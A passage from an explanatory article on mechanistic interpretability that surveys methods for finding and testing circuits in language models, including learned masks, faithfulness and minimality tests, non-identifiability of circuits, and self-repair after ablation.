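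Gradient descent makes small adjustments, which are impossible for a mask entry that must be 0 or 1. The usual solution is to allow values in between during training. A component with mask value m then outputs m·a + (1 − m)·ã, a mixture of its own activation a and the replacement value ã. But a component with a mask value of 0.3 is neither in the sub-network nor out of it, and the penalty also pushes the mask values of useful components below 1.

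The hard-concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced in 2018, makes exact zeros and ones common. Each component gets a trainable number θ. At every training step, the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

s = σ((log u − log(1 − u) + θ) / β)
m = s stretched to the range −0.1 to 1.1, then cut off at 0 and 1

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is usually 2/3. With θ = 0, a draw of u = 0.05 gives a mask value of exactly 0, u = 0.5 gives 0.5, and u = 0.95 gives exactly 1. The penalty is the probability that the mask value is above 0, which for these settings is about σ(θ + 1.6). This is 0.83 when θ is 0 and 0.20 when θ is −3. It changes smoothly with θ, so gradient descent can reduce it, and its sum over all components is the expected number that are at least partly on.

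The Gumbel-sigmoid method uses the same kind of noise but rounds s to 0 or 1 before running the model, so every component is fully on or fully off. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the backward pass ignores it and uses the gradient of s instead. This is called the straight-through estimator. If s is 0.62, the model runs with the component on, but the update uses the slope of the logistic curve at that point, 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 0.24, divided by a temperature setting. The drawback is that this isn't the true gradient of the computation the model ran.

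After training, the researcher removes the noise and applies a threshold, so that each mask entry becomes 0 or 1. The researcher must then test the sub-network again, because rounding 0.6 up to 1 or 0.4 down to 0 changes what the model computes. A high score on this test could arise because the search itself trained the network to do part of the task.

The penalty controls the size of the sub-network only indirectly, so a researcher who wants several sizes has to train several masks. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) replaces the penalty with a budget k, drawn at random at each training step. Every component has one score, and a shared constant shifts all the scores until the mask values add up to k. For example, with scores of 2, 0 and −2, the mask values are 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04 for a budget of 1, and 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29 for a budget of 2. Training under all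 budgets produces a single ranking of the components, which gives a sub-network of any size. After one step of plain gradient descent, the method's scores are on average a version of integrated gradients, and further training can correct them.

Because a mask switches off many components together, training can account for how they interact. But the objective above only rewards a sub-network for working in isolation. If two heads are redundant, the penalty will remove one from the sub-network, and that head can still perform the task when the researcher switches the sub-network off. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' method, JuntaLearner, therefore uses training to find the set of components whose removal does the most harm, starting with large sets and shrinking them.

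JuntaLearner and the Matryoshka method were compared on fifteen combinations of model and task, using attention heads only. The Matryoshka circuits performed better when run alone in eight of the fifteen. Removing JuntaLearner's circuits did more damage in twelve, and in thirteen after subtracting the damage to other tasks. The choice of objective therefore affects whether the resulting sub-network is likely to support a claim of sufficiency or one of necessity.

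### Looking for an intermediate result

The methods so far look for components that matter to the final answer. Circuit probing, introduced in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (Lepori, Serre and Pavlick, 2023), looks for components that compute an intermediate variable, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. It trains a mask over the neurons in one attention or MLP block, rewarding outputs that point in similar directions when the variable has the same value and in different directions when it doesn't, with the usual penalty on the sub-network's size. If a very simple classifier, given one example per value, can then sort new outputs correctly, the block probably computes the variable.

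Lepori and colleagues first tried this on small transformers trained on arithmetic. One model had to compute a² − b², keeping only the remainder after division by 113. It could square both numbers and subtract, or multiply (a + b) by (a − b). Circuit probing found a² and −b² in the attention block but neither a + b nor a − b, so the model had learned the first method. Ordinary probes gave the same result here.

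The methods gave different results on another model, which computed a² + b and so did not need b². Linear and nonlinear probes read b² from the model's activations with 100% accuracy, because anything that identifies b also identifies b². Circuit probing had 54.9% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

The researcher can also remove the circuit and test the rest of the network. One model was trained on two tasks that shared one variable and each had one variable of its own. Removing the circuit for the first task's own variable left 3.2% accuracy on that task and 28.1% on the second. Removing the circuit for the second task's own variable left 4.8% on that task and 48% on the first. This is the pattern of a double dissociation, but each removal also greatly reduced accuracy on the task it was supposed to leave intact.

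In GPT-2 small, Lepori and colleagues found circuits in the attention block of layer 6 for the grammatical number (singular or plural) of a verb's subject and of the noun that "himself" or "themselves" refers to. Removing them made the model worse at choosing the right form, while removing random sets of the same size did not. In the larger GPT-2 Medium, they found no such circuit for verbs. Removal alone can mislead here as well. Removing the supposed b² circuit destroyed performance even in the model that the first test had shown didn't compute b².

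### Learning how to prune

ACDC, gradient scores and learned masks all start again for each new task. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, used reinforcement learning to train one policy, a small neural network that chooses which connections to cut, for use on many tasks. The policy works on GPT-2 small and begins with the 3,000 connections that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step it can cut 1, 3, 10 or 30 connections, cut everything coming out of one component, or stop. The reward for each step is the change in

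Φ = w(1 − k/3000) − λ max(0, τ − f)

where k is the number of connections left, w and λ are weights, and f is faithfulness, which Khadka computes from the KL divergence. The policy gains a little for each connection it removes and loses a lot if f falls below the target τ.

Khadka trained the policy on twelve variants of three tasks, then froze it and applied it to seven others. Earlier researchers had named 44 important components across six of those seven tasks, and the policy's circuits contained 42 of them. On a simple logic puzzle, the policy kept 1,175 connections with a faithfulness of 0.826. After brief extra training on that puzzle, it kept 290 connections with a faithfulness of 0.92. In nine of ten comparisons, its circuits were at least as faithful as circuits made from the same number of top-ranked EAP-IG connections, so the policy adds something to the ranking it starts from.

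The next table shows how many connections each method kept for a target faithfulness of 0.9, with the faithfulness it reached in brackets. The policy had extra training on the last two tasks.

| Task | ACDC | ACDC's forward passes | EAP-IG | Khadka's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later year | 84 (0.94) | 4,383 | 100 (0.93) | 464 (0.98) |
| Indirect object | 211 (0.90) | 11,918 | 1,000 (0.91) | 1,123 (0.96) |
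| Simple logic puzzle | 108 (0.93) | 7,682 | 3,000 (0.90) | 290 (0.92) |
| Capital of a country | 113 (0.72) | 5,171 | 3,000 (0.89) | 650 (0.89) |

ACDC found the smallest circuit that reached the target on nine of the ten tasks in the full comparison. The exception was naming a country's capital, where no threshold that Khadka tried got above 0.72. Applying the policy takes about 2,500 forward passes, but the extra training takes about 40,000 per task and the original training took about 600,000. Khadka does not claim that the policy needs fewer passes overall. The experiment shows that a pruning procedure can carry over to new tasks, but for now ACDC is the better way to find a small circuit in GPT-2 small.

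### Cost, scale and current standings

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, EAP-IG also needed 1.5 to 5 times as many connections as ACDC to be faithful. With equal numbers of connections, EAP-IG's circuits for copying a sequence kept 2–15% of the model's accuracy in the four larger models, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. But the computation ACDC needs grows with the number of connections, which grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so ACDC soon becomes impractical. EAP-IG is the recommended default in *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that includes ACDC, gradient methods and a learned mask. In models with experts, one can choose the sub-network with even less computation by using the router's record of which experts a subject area activates.

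*MIB* compares methods on four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, though it doesn't include ACDC. It tests each method's circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. It then computes two scores. CPR is the area under this curve, and higher is better. CMD is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better. In the original 2025 results, EAP-IG did best on average. For the indirect-object task in Llama, its CMD was 0.01, against 0.74 for random circuits, but on hard science questions it was 0.22. A learned-mask method came close on the smaller models but needed too much memory for the larger ones. Even measuring the effect of every connection exactly didn't always work well. On the indirect-object task, it had a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5.

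Later entries mostly combined or refined these methods. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the highest CPR scores generally came from averaging three kinds of gradient score with a learned mask that started from EAP-IG's scores. Another team did especially well on CMD by discarding connections that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others.

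The Matryoshka method then took first place on the public leaderboard in 2026 with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. But circuits that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits favor the right answer much more strongly than the model does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the Matryoshka method with their own competing method, JuntaLearner, using 1 − CMD, which counts overshooting as an error. Over twelve combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner totaled 9.1 out of a possible 12 and the Matryoshka method 1.0, although these circuits consisted of whole components, while the leaderboard result is for connections. The Matryoshka paper acknowledges the problem with CPR and adds a measure of how often small circuits still favor the right answer. On that measure, the method's standard version sometimes scores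 slightly below integrated gradients.

Simple methods also remain competitive. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested one on attention heads that measures each head's effect exactly and ranks the heads by how much they help. It scored almost the same as JuntaLearner with one fixed setting per model, with 0.64 against 0.65 for removal and 0.59 for both in isolation. On Llama 3.1 8B, JuntaLearner took 14–16 minutes on its slowest task and exact measurement took 97, but exact measurement was faster on the two smaller models.

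A common compromise is to shortlist connections with gradients and then use a slower method on the shortlist. Syed and colleagues got better results by running ACDC on the connections EAP had kept than by using EAP alone. But the second method can't recover a connection wrongly left off the shortlist. Khadka had to leave out the induction task because, in GPT-2 small, the shortlist contained no faithful circuit for it until it included about 16,000 connections, half of the whole graph.

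## How is a restricted run judged, and can several sub-networks pass?

Faithfulness alone is a weak standard, because the whole network is perfectly faithful to itself and a sub-network can be faithful while leaving out half of the components the model uses. Wang and colleagues therefore judged their indirect-object circuit by two more criteria. A circuit is complete if it contains every component the model uses for the task, and minimal if it contains no irrelevant ones.

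### Completeness and minimality

To test completeness, Wang and colleagues damaged the circuit and the model in the same way and compared them. If K is a set of components inside the circuit C, then

|m(C without K) − m(M without K)|

should be small for every choice of K, where m is the task score and M is the full model. Suppose two heads can each supply the answer and the circuit contains only head 1. The circuit is faithful. But removing head 1 from both exposes the gap, because the model still answers with head 2 and the circuit can't.

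A circuit passes the minimality test if, for each component v, there is a set K of other components such that removing v changes the circuit's score once K is gone. The test removes K first because v may be a backup for another component. If the circuit contains both head 1 and its backup, head 2, removing head 2 has an effect only once head 1 is gone.

Both tests have gaps. The indirect-object circuit has 26 heads and so about 67 million possible sets K. That is far too many to try, so the circuit and the model may diverge on an untested one. A component can also pass the minimality test because of a K that never arises when the model runs normally. A minimal circuit can be incomplete, since head 1 alone is faithful and minimal but not complete. Wang and colleagues' circuit did much better than a simpler faithful circuit, but they acknowledge that it failed the hardest tests.

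### What an average score can hide

GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name on fewer than 1% of indirect-object prompts, so a circuit could mishandle all of those prompts with little effect on its average score. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) therefore scored the model's right and wrong answers separately. With averages as replacement values, the hand-found circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956. It made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model gets right, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuit gave the right answer on the other 84.8%. Circuits found by three automatic search methods reproduced between 11.4% and 41.7% of the model's errors.

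The rarity of errors doesn't fully explain this. When the team searched a small Gemma 2 model for a circuit for hard science questions, 38% of the examples were ones the model gets wrong. A circuit with 1% of the connections still reproduced 80.3% of the right answers and only 54.4% of the wrong ones. Part of the gap may arise because errors tend to be near-ties that any small disturbance can flip. When Zhang and colleagues compared right and wrong answers that the model had given with similar confidence, several of the gaps on science questions shrank, but the indirect-object gap remained. They then switched some omitted attention heads back on at particular token positions, making 63 additions in all. On new prompts, this raised the share of errors reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on right answers by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size had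 less effect. Heads outside the circuit therefore affect the model's answers, even though the circuit's average score is nearly perfect without them.

Another way to find hidden failures is to look for the worst prompts, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did for three published circuits in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. For each circuit, they paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 altered prompts and measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's predictions for all million pairs. The indirect-object circuit averaged 5.15, with a worst case of 14.64. Its worst prompts often involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that something outside the circuit becomes active in romantic contexts. The docstring circuit, which completes a Python function's documentation, averaged 3.91 and reached 12.07. The greater-than circuit, which completes a date range with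 a later year, averaged 2.09 and reached 5.31, and even in its ten worst cases its top answer matched the model's. This test is harsher than most because the altered prompts could differ in the object and the place as well as the names. By the paper's calculation, it needs only about 1,050 independent prompts to give an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence.

Scores for single prompts can also make a circuit look worse than it is. Wu and colleagues measured faithfulness by how far the circuit's output moves between the altered and the original prompt, divided by how far the full model's output moves. Suppose the full model's output moves by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21. The ratio is 21, where 1 is perfect, although the two differ by only 0.2. If the model's output moves by 4 on another prompt and the circuit's by 3, the ratio is 0.75, much closer to perfect, although the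 difference is now 1. Wu and colleagues found that the most extreme scores mostly came from prompts where the full model's output hardly moved, even when they had searched for a separate circuit for each prompt. This explains many of the extreme percentages in earlier work, but not the missed errors or the romantic objects, because neither of those measures divides by the model's own score.

### Six circuits and three strict tests

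Shi and colleagues turned the criteria into three statistical tests. Each test assumes a null hypothesis is true until the data make it implausible. In all three, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal, so a circuit passes if the data don't rule that out.

The equivalence test is about faithfulness. If a circuit really matches the model, each should score higher than the other about half the time. With s for the score on one prompt X, the null hypothesis is

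|P(s(C(X)) > s(M(X))) − 1/2| < 0.1

which means that the circuit beats the model on between 40% and 60% of prompts.

The independence test checks for completeness, meaning whether the circuit contains everything relevant to the task. It removes the circuit and scores the rest of the model, called the complement. If the circuit is complete, the complement's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full model's score on it, and this is the null hypothesis. The test measures how strongly the two scores are related, then shuffles the scores many times to see how strong a relation arises by chance.

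The minimality test checks whether the circuit contains connections it doesn't need. It removes one of the circuit's connections and measures the average change in the score. For comparison, it adds a random path to the circuit, removes one of the added connections, and measures the change again. It repeats this comparison step 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. The null hypothesis is that more than 90% of these random removals have a smaller effect than removing the circuit's own connection. If the test rejects this hypothesis for any connection, after correcting for multiple tests, the circuit fails.

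Shi and colleagues applied the tests to two hard-coded circuits, built with the Tracr compiler, and four that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Model | Beats the model on | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of "x" so far | Hard-coded | Identical scores | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Reversing a sequence | Hard-coded | Identical scores | Pass | Pass | Pass |
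| Induction | Two layers, attention only | 3% of prompts | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Four layers, attention only | 10% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 24% | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 7% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The docstring circuit's one pass is doubtful, because the paper's appendix counts it as a failure and reports that fewer than half of the circuit's connections stood out from the random ones. The failures of minimality in GPT-2 small are clear, because about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit, could be removed with little change in faithfulness.

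The other two tests need more careful interpretation. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit scores below the model but ignores the size of the difference, so a circuit that always scores 0.001 below the model fails, while one that scores far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the rest passes. The independence test can fail a circuit for leaving behind a faint trace of the task. Passing doesn't prove that a circuit has no flaw, because a test with too little data will also fail to rule out the null hypothesis. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests would miss a real flaw.

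### Random sub-networks as a baseline

The same four circuits do much better when compared with random sub-networks. Shi and colleagues built 100 random sub-networks of each size by adding random paths from the input to the output until they had the desired number of connections. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random sub-networks with 90% of the model's connections, and the docstring and induction circuits were more faithful than those with 30%.

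A circuit can fail all the strict tests and still beat random sub-networks, because the strict tests check whether anything is missing or superfluous, while the comparison with random sub-networks checks whether the choice of connections was better than luck. Suppose that on every prompt the right answer leads by 4.0 logits in the full model, by 3.3 in the circuit and by 0.5 in a typical random sub-network. The circuit fails the equivalence test because it loses to the model every time, but it also beats the typical random sub-network every time.

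Even a very large random sub-network can be easy to beat. If a task needs 50 particular connections, and a random sub-network has an independent 90% chance of including each one, it includes all 50 only about 0.5% of the time. A circuit can therefore beat it by containing the essential connections, even if it also contains many that the task doesn't need. The random sets in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* are easier still to beat, because their connections don't have to form a path from input to output.

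The same comparison can be made for removal. Removing any of the four circuits did significantly more damage than removing random connections from outside it, but this was no longer true of the docstring circuit when Shi and colleagues drew the random connections from the whole model. Oddly, when values from altered prompts replaced the removed parts of GPT-2 small, removing just the indirect-object or greater-than circuit did more harm than removing the entire model. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that damage from removal is not enough to judge a circuit by.

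### 85 perfect circuits in one small network

Even if one circuit passed every test, others might pass too. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data determine a single value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of a network are identifiable in this sense. They chose networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation.

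The network in their main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. They then ran every possible sub-network with everything else deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

They next asked what the neurons in each of these circuits compute. XOR has more than one recipe, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". A neuron's activations may also fit several logic gates, depending on the cutoff between 0 and 1. On average, each of the 85 circuits had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543 interpretations of one tiny network. The team also worked in the opposite direction. They started from two recipes and searched for neurons whose activations, when swapped between inputs, behaved like each recipe's intermediate steps. Both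 recipes fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training one network on several logic gates reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity, but the effect levelled off after four gates. In a larger network they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

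These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise the team added, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The count of 85 uses isolation alone, so it can include both a circuit and the same circuit with a useless connection added. A minimality test would remove some of these. But Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

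### How circuits change with prompts and settings

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, but researchers can repeat the search and check whether it finds the same circuit. The usual measure of similarity is the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections each, with 50 in common, score 50/150, or about 0.33.

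Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated gradient-based circuit searches on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, resampling each dataset 100 times, rewording the prompts and changing the search settings. Nearly every kind of change produced substantially different circuits. Gradient-based searches only approximate each connection's effect, but approximation isn't the only source of variation. When they measured the exact effects on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, these also varied widely from prompt to prompt, so a connection's average importance depends on which prompts are in the sample. A circuit can therefore do well on every test in one study even though a search on a new sample of prompts would find a different circuit.

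In June 2026, Wu and colleagues traced much of the change under rewording to sentence templates. They took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in different templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost nothing across groups. The indirect-object and greater-than tasks also had different circuits for different templates. Because a task can be phrased in endless ways, Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for it may be impossible to find. In one example, an intervention based on another prompt's circuit was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular ones.

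They also tested the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues, whose circuits are unusually small. Circuits for different templates overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did circuits for different tasks. The overlap may therefore have increased only because each component is used for more tasks.

### Different circuits with one mechanism

Wu and colleagues' conclusion depends on inferring that circuits with different connections perform different computations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, also from June 2026, tests that inference on 75 circuits for a sequence-copying task. The model reads five words, a target word, ten distracting words and the first five words again, and must then produce the target. The template stays the same throughout, while the words come from one of four bands, grouped by how often they appear in the models' training text, or from a mixture of all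 four. The team ran ACDC three times for each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which have 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

The circuits differed, and more so in larger models. In the largest, circuits from different bands had an average Jaccard index of 0.366. But circuits from repeated searches within one band had an index of only 0.385, so most of the difference came from the search itself. Only 21–27% of the connections found for a band appeared in all three searches. Yet when the team tested circuits on data from another search in the same band, the circuits were 99.0–101.7% as accurate as on their own data, depending on the model.

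If connections found only for rare words serve a special function for those words, they should help most with rare words. To test this, the team added each condition's unique connections to the core that all five conditions shared. In the largest model, these connections helped with other words 97% as much as with the words they were found for. The ratio was lowest, at 81%, in the smallest model, which is poor at the task. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the strictly shared core lacked.

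Apparent counterevidence comes from the largest model, where circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, while circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer ones. The paper attributes this gap to size, because the circuits for rarer words are larger and contain most of the others' connections. A second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, supports this explanation. Circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger there, and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Connections unique to one band's circuit still helped other bands 94–99% as much as their own.

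The team also checked that its method could detect different mechanisms if they existed. It trained small transformers to follow a cue at the start of the prompt, which indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, switching off attention heads impaired copying but not recall from the table, and switching off MLP blocks did the reverse. Circuits for the same rule had an average Jaccard index of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for circuits for different rules. This time, one rule's unique connections did not help with the other rule (a ratio of −0.056).

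The two June studies are compatible. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changes the words but keeps the template, while Wu and colleagues found their sharpest differences between templates. They also found an overlap of almost zero, much lower than any in the copying experiment. The model may well use different mechanisms for different templates, but showing this would require the same kind of transfer test, with each template's circuit run on the other templates' prompts. The copying result comes from only one family of models, and the experiment would miss differences in the token positions at which a connection matters.

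### Storage when several sub-networks pass

Suppose component A holds the fact that Paris is the capital of France, and either B or C can carry it to the output. One search may return A and B, and the next A and C. Both sub-networks pass when run alone, but only A holds the fact. If A and D each hold the fact instead, two searches could return sub-networks with nothing in common, and "the fact is in A" would be true but incomplete. A single passing sub-network can't show which case applies.

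*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* recommends running the search at least three times and keeping the connections that appear in most of the results. Requiring a connection to appear every time is too strict, because in the largest model the connections common to all five conditions kept only about 14% of the circuits' accuracy. Searches that use the same method may agree because of a bias in that method, so agreement from a different method is better evidence.

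One reply is that a network's behaviour need not have a single correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss several versions of this view. A pragmatist may accept any explanation that lets us predict and control the network's behaviour. Philosophers of science also recognise that explanations can coexist when they serve different purposes or simplify in different ways. For example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

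The reply works for claims about sufficiency, since "A and B can produce the answer" and "A and C can produce the answer" are both true. It doesn't support the claim that the fact is in one sub-network and nowhere else, because two such claims about different places can't both be true. Méloux and colleagues also held the purpose and the kind of simplification fixed in their experiments, so the usual reasons for accepting rival explanations don't apply. How much this matters depends on the goal. Any faithful sub-network is enough to predict the model's answers about France, at least for prompts like those used to test it, but deleting the fact requires finding every part of the network that can supply it.

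## What does it show when a restricted network answers differently?

Switching off part of a network can leave its answer intact, ruin it, improve it, or turn it into a different answer that still makes sense. The outcome depends partly on how the remaining parts work with the missing one, so a part may be in use even if removing it does no harm, and may not be vital even if removing it ruins the answer.

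### Two parts, three arrangements

A network with two parts, A and B, might score 0 when both are off. If either part can supply the whole answer, the network scores 4 whenever at least one is on. If B can only work on A's output, the network scores 4 only when both are on. If A adds 5 and B subtracts 2, the network scores 3 when both are on.

| Arrangement | Full network | A alone | A removed |
|---|---|---|---|
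| Either part suffices | 4 | 4 (100%) | 4 (100%) |
| Both parts are needed | 4 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| A adds 5, B subtracts 2 | 3 | 5 (167%) | −2 (−67%) |

Redundant heads are an example of the row where either part suffices, and an induction head with its partner is an example of the row where both are needed. In both rows, testing B would give the same results as testing A, so the tests give no reason to place the answer in one part rather than the other. When B works against A, A alone scores 167% of the whole network's score, and removing B improves the network.

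Running every combination tells the arrangements apart. With m for the score, the interaction between the parts is

I = m(A and B) − m(A) − m(B) + m(neither)

This is −4 if either part suffices, +4 if both are needed, and 0 if their contributions simply add up.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls these arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates and reports all three in the indirect-object task. AND gates nearly always combined connections from components with different functions. OR gates usually joined components in nearby layers, while ADDER gates often combined early layers with late ones.

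### Self-repair

Researchers call it self-repair when later components make up for a removed one, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured the importance of each layer in a 7-billion-parameter language model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla type. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and measured two effects. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit while everything else stays fixed. The total effect is how far the logit falls when the layer's output is replaced and all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because later layers also lose an input.

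In one example, the team replaced the output of attention layer 18 with its output on other prompts. Attention layer 20 then contributed more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit now lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they offset about 70% of the drop in the logit.

Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it can't rely on any one of them. But this model was trained without dropout. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes break components by accident, which would reward robustness, though they call this conjecture.

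Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at single attention heads on ordinary text, and defined

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up the other 0.3. This is called self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head raised the right token's logit.

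Part of the repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before producing logits, a transformer divides its running sum by a number S that is proportional to the sum's length. Removing a head usually makes the sum shorter, so the new divisor S′ is smaller and everything left in the sum counts for more:

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The change is 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so more than half of the loss comes back without any other component changing its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

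Another mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. If the head is removed, the neuron no longer subtracts 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often produced much of this effect, but they differed from prompt to prompt.

Any claim about storage depends on how the network compensates for the damage. If a backup head supplies the answer, the network has a second way to produce it. But rescaling and anti-erasure can hide the same amount of damage even when there is no second copy.

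### Compensation or release?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent repair is mostly opposition that was already there. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The team gradually varied the signal in these neurons and measured how much certain later components contributed to the right verdict.

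On their scale, λ = 1 is a neuron's normal value, λ = −1 is its value for a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and λ = 0 is halfway between. If later components were emergency backups, they should do nothing until the signal falls below some level and then switch on. Instead, their contributions roughly followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

If own is 0 and γ is −2, the component lowers the verdict's score by 2 in a normal run and has no effect on it at the midpoint. Removing the signal therefore raises the score by 2, which looks like repair, but the component has only stopped opposing the signal. Of 81 single neurons and similarly small components, 68 responded reliably; 52 of those opposed the signal and 16 passed it on. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads the experiment could reach followed the law, and all seven opposed the signal.

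The straight line is good evidence against a sudden switch. But the experiment covers one main task, and the team chose components whose output weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the proportion of opposing components may differ on other tasks or in a different selection. Rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the response. That need not contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because removing a head usually shortens the running sum, while giving a neuron its opposite value doesn't necessarily do so.

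Layers oppose each other in ordinary runs too. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. The opposition grew or shrank almost linearly as they scaled the previous layer's output. When they removed that output, the similarity became positive in some layers, especially early ones. If the next layer had only stopped opposing, the similarity would have risen only to zero, so that layer seems to have supplied some of what was missing. GPT-2 has backup heads but doesn't show this pattern between layers, so the pattern can't explain all self-repair.

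Those backup heads seem able to copy names themselves. Rushing and Nanda observed them doing so on more general text, with nothing removed from the network. The heads also began copying names when given the running sum that the name movers normally read. One explanation is that both groups copy a name if it hasn't been copied yet, and the name movers usually do so first.

### Less repair in larger models

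In November 2026, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how these mechanisms change with model size. They removed heads that retrieve the right name in the indirect-object task and split the result into

harm = deficit − release − backup − normalisation

The deficit is the removed heads' direct contribution. Release is the weakening of heads that suppress the answer, backup is the net change in all other heads and MLP layers, and normalisation is the effect of rescaling. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Backup contributed 0.51, release 0.32 and normalisation about 0.14.

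The team then compared six Pythia models at a deficit of 0.5 logits. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, recovered about 0.55 logits, so it ended up slightly better than before. The largest, with 12 billion, was still about 0.38 logits worse off. The smallest model had more suppression to release, equal to about 25% of the right name's lead, compared with 5% in the largest.

The largest model still had useful backup heads. In a test with a deficit of 0.85, harm was 0.58 when all components could respond, but 0.88 when the team held selected backup heads at their normal outputs. Other components may have changed in the opposite direction and cancelled some of the backup heads' benefit. At least for this task, then, finding that a removal is harmless in a small model is weak evidence that it will be harmless in a larger one.

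Self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) shows that in models that make predictions from tables of data, performance drops right after a skipped layer and recovers in later ones. But in one model, TabPFN 2.5, skipping an early layer usually caused lasting damage. A language model may also compensate for a missing fact by reasoning step by step from other facts.

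### Twelve neurons that reproduce a prediction

All three arrangements appear in an October 2026 experiment by Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, reported in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active respond at each token. This forces neurons to specialise, which makes the model useful for testing interpretability methods.

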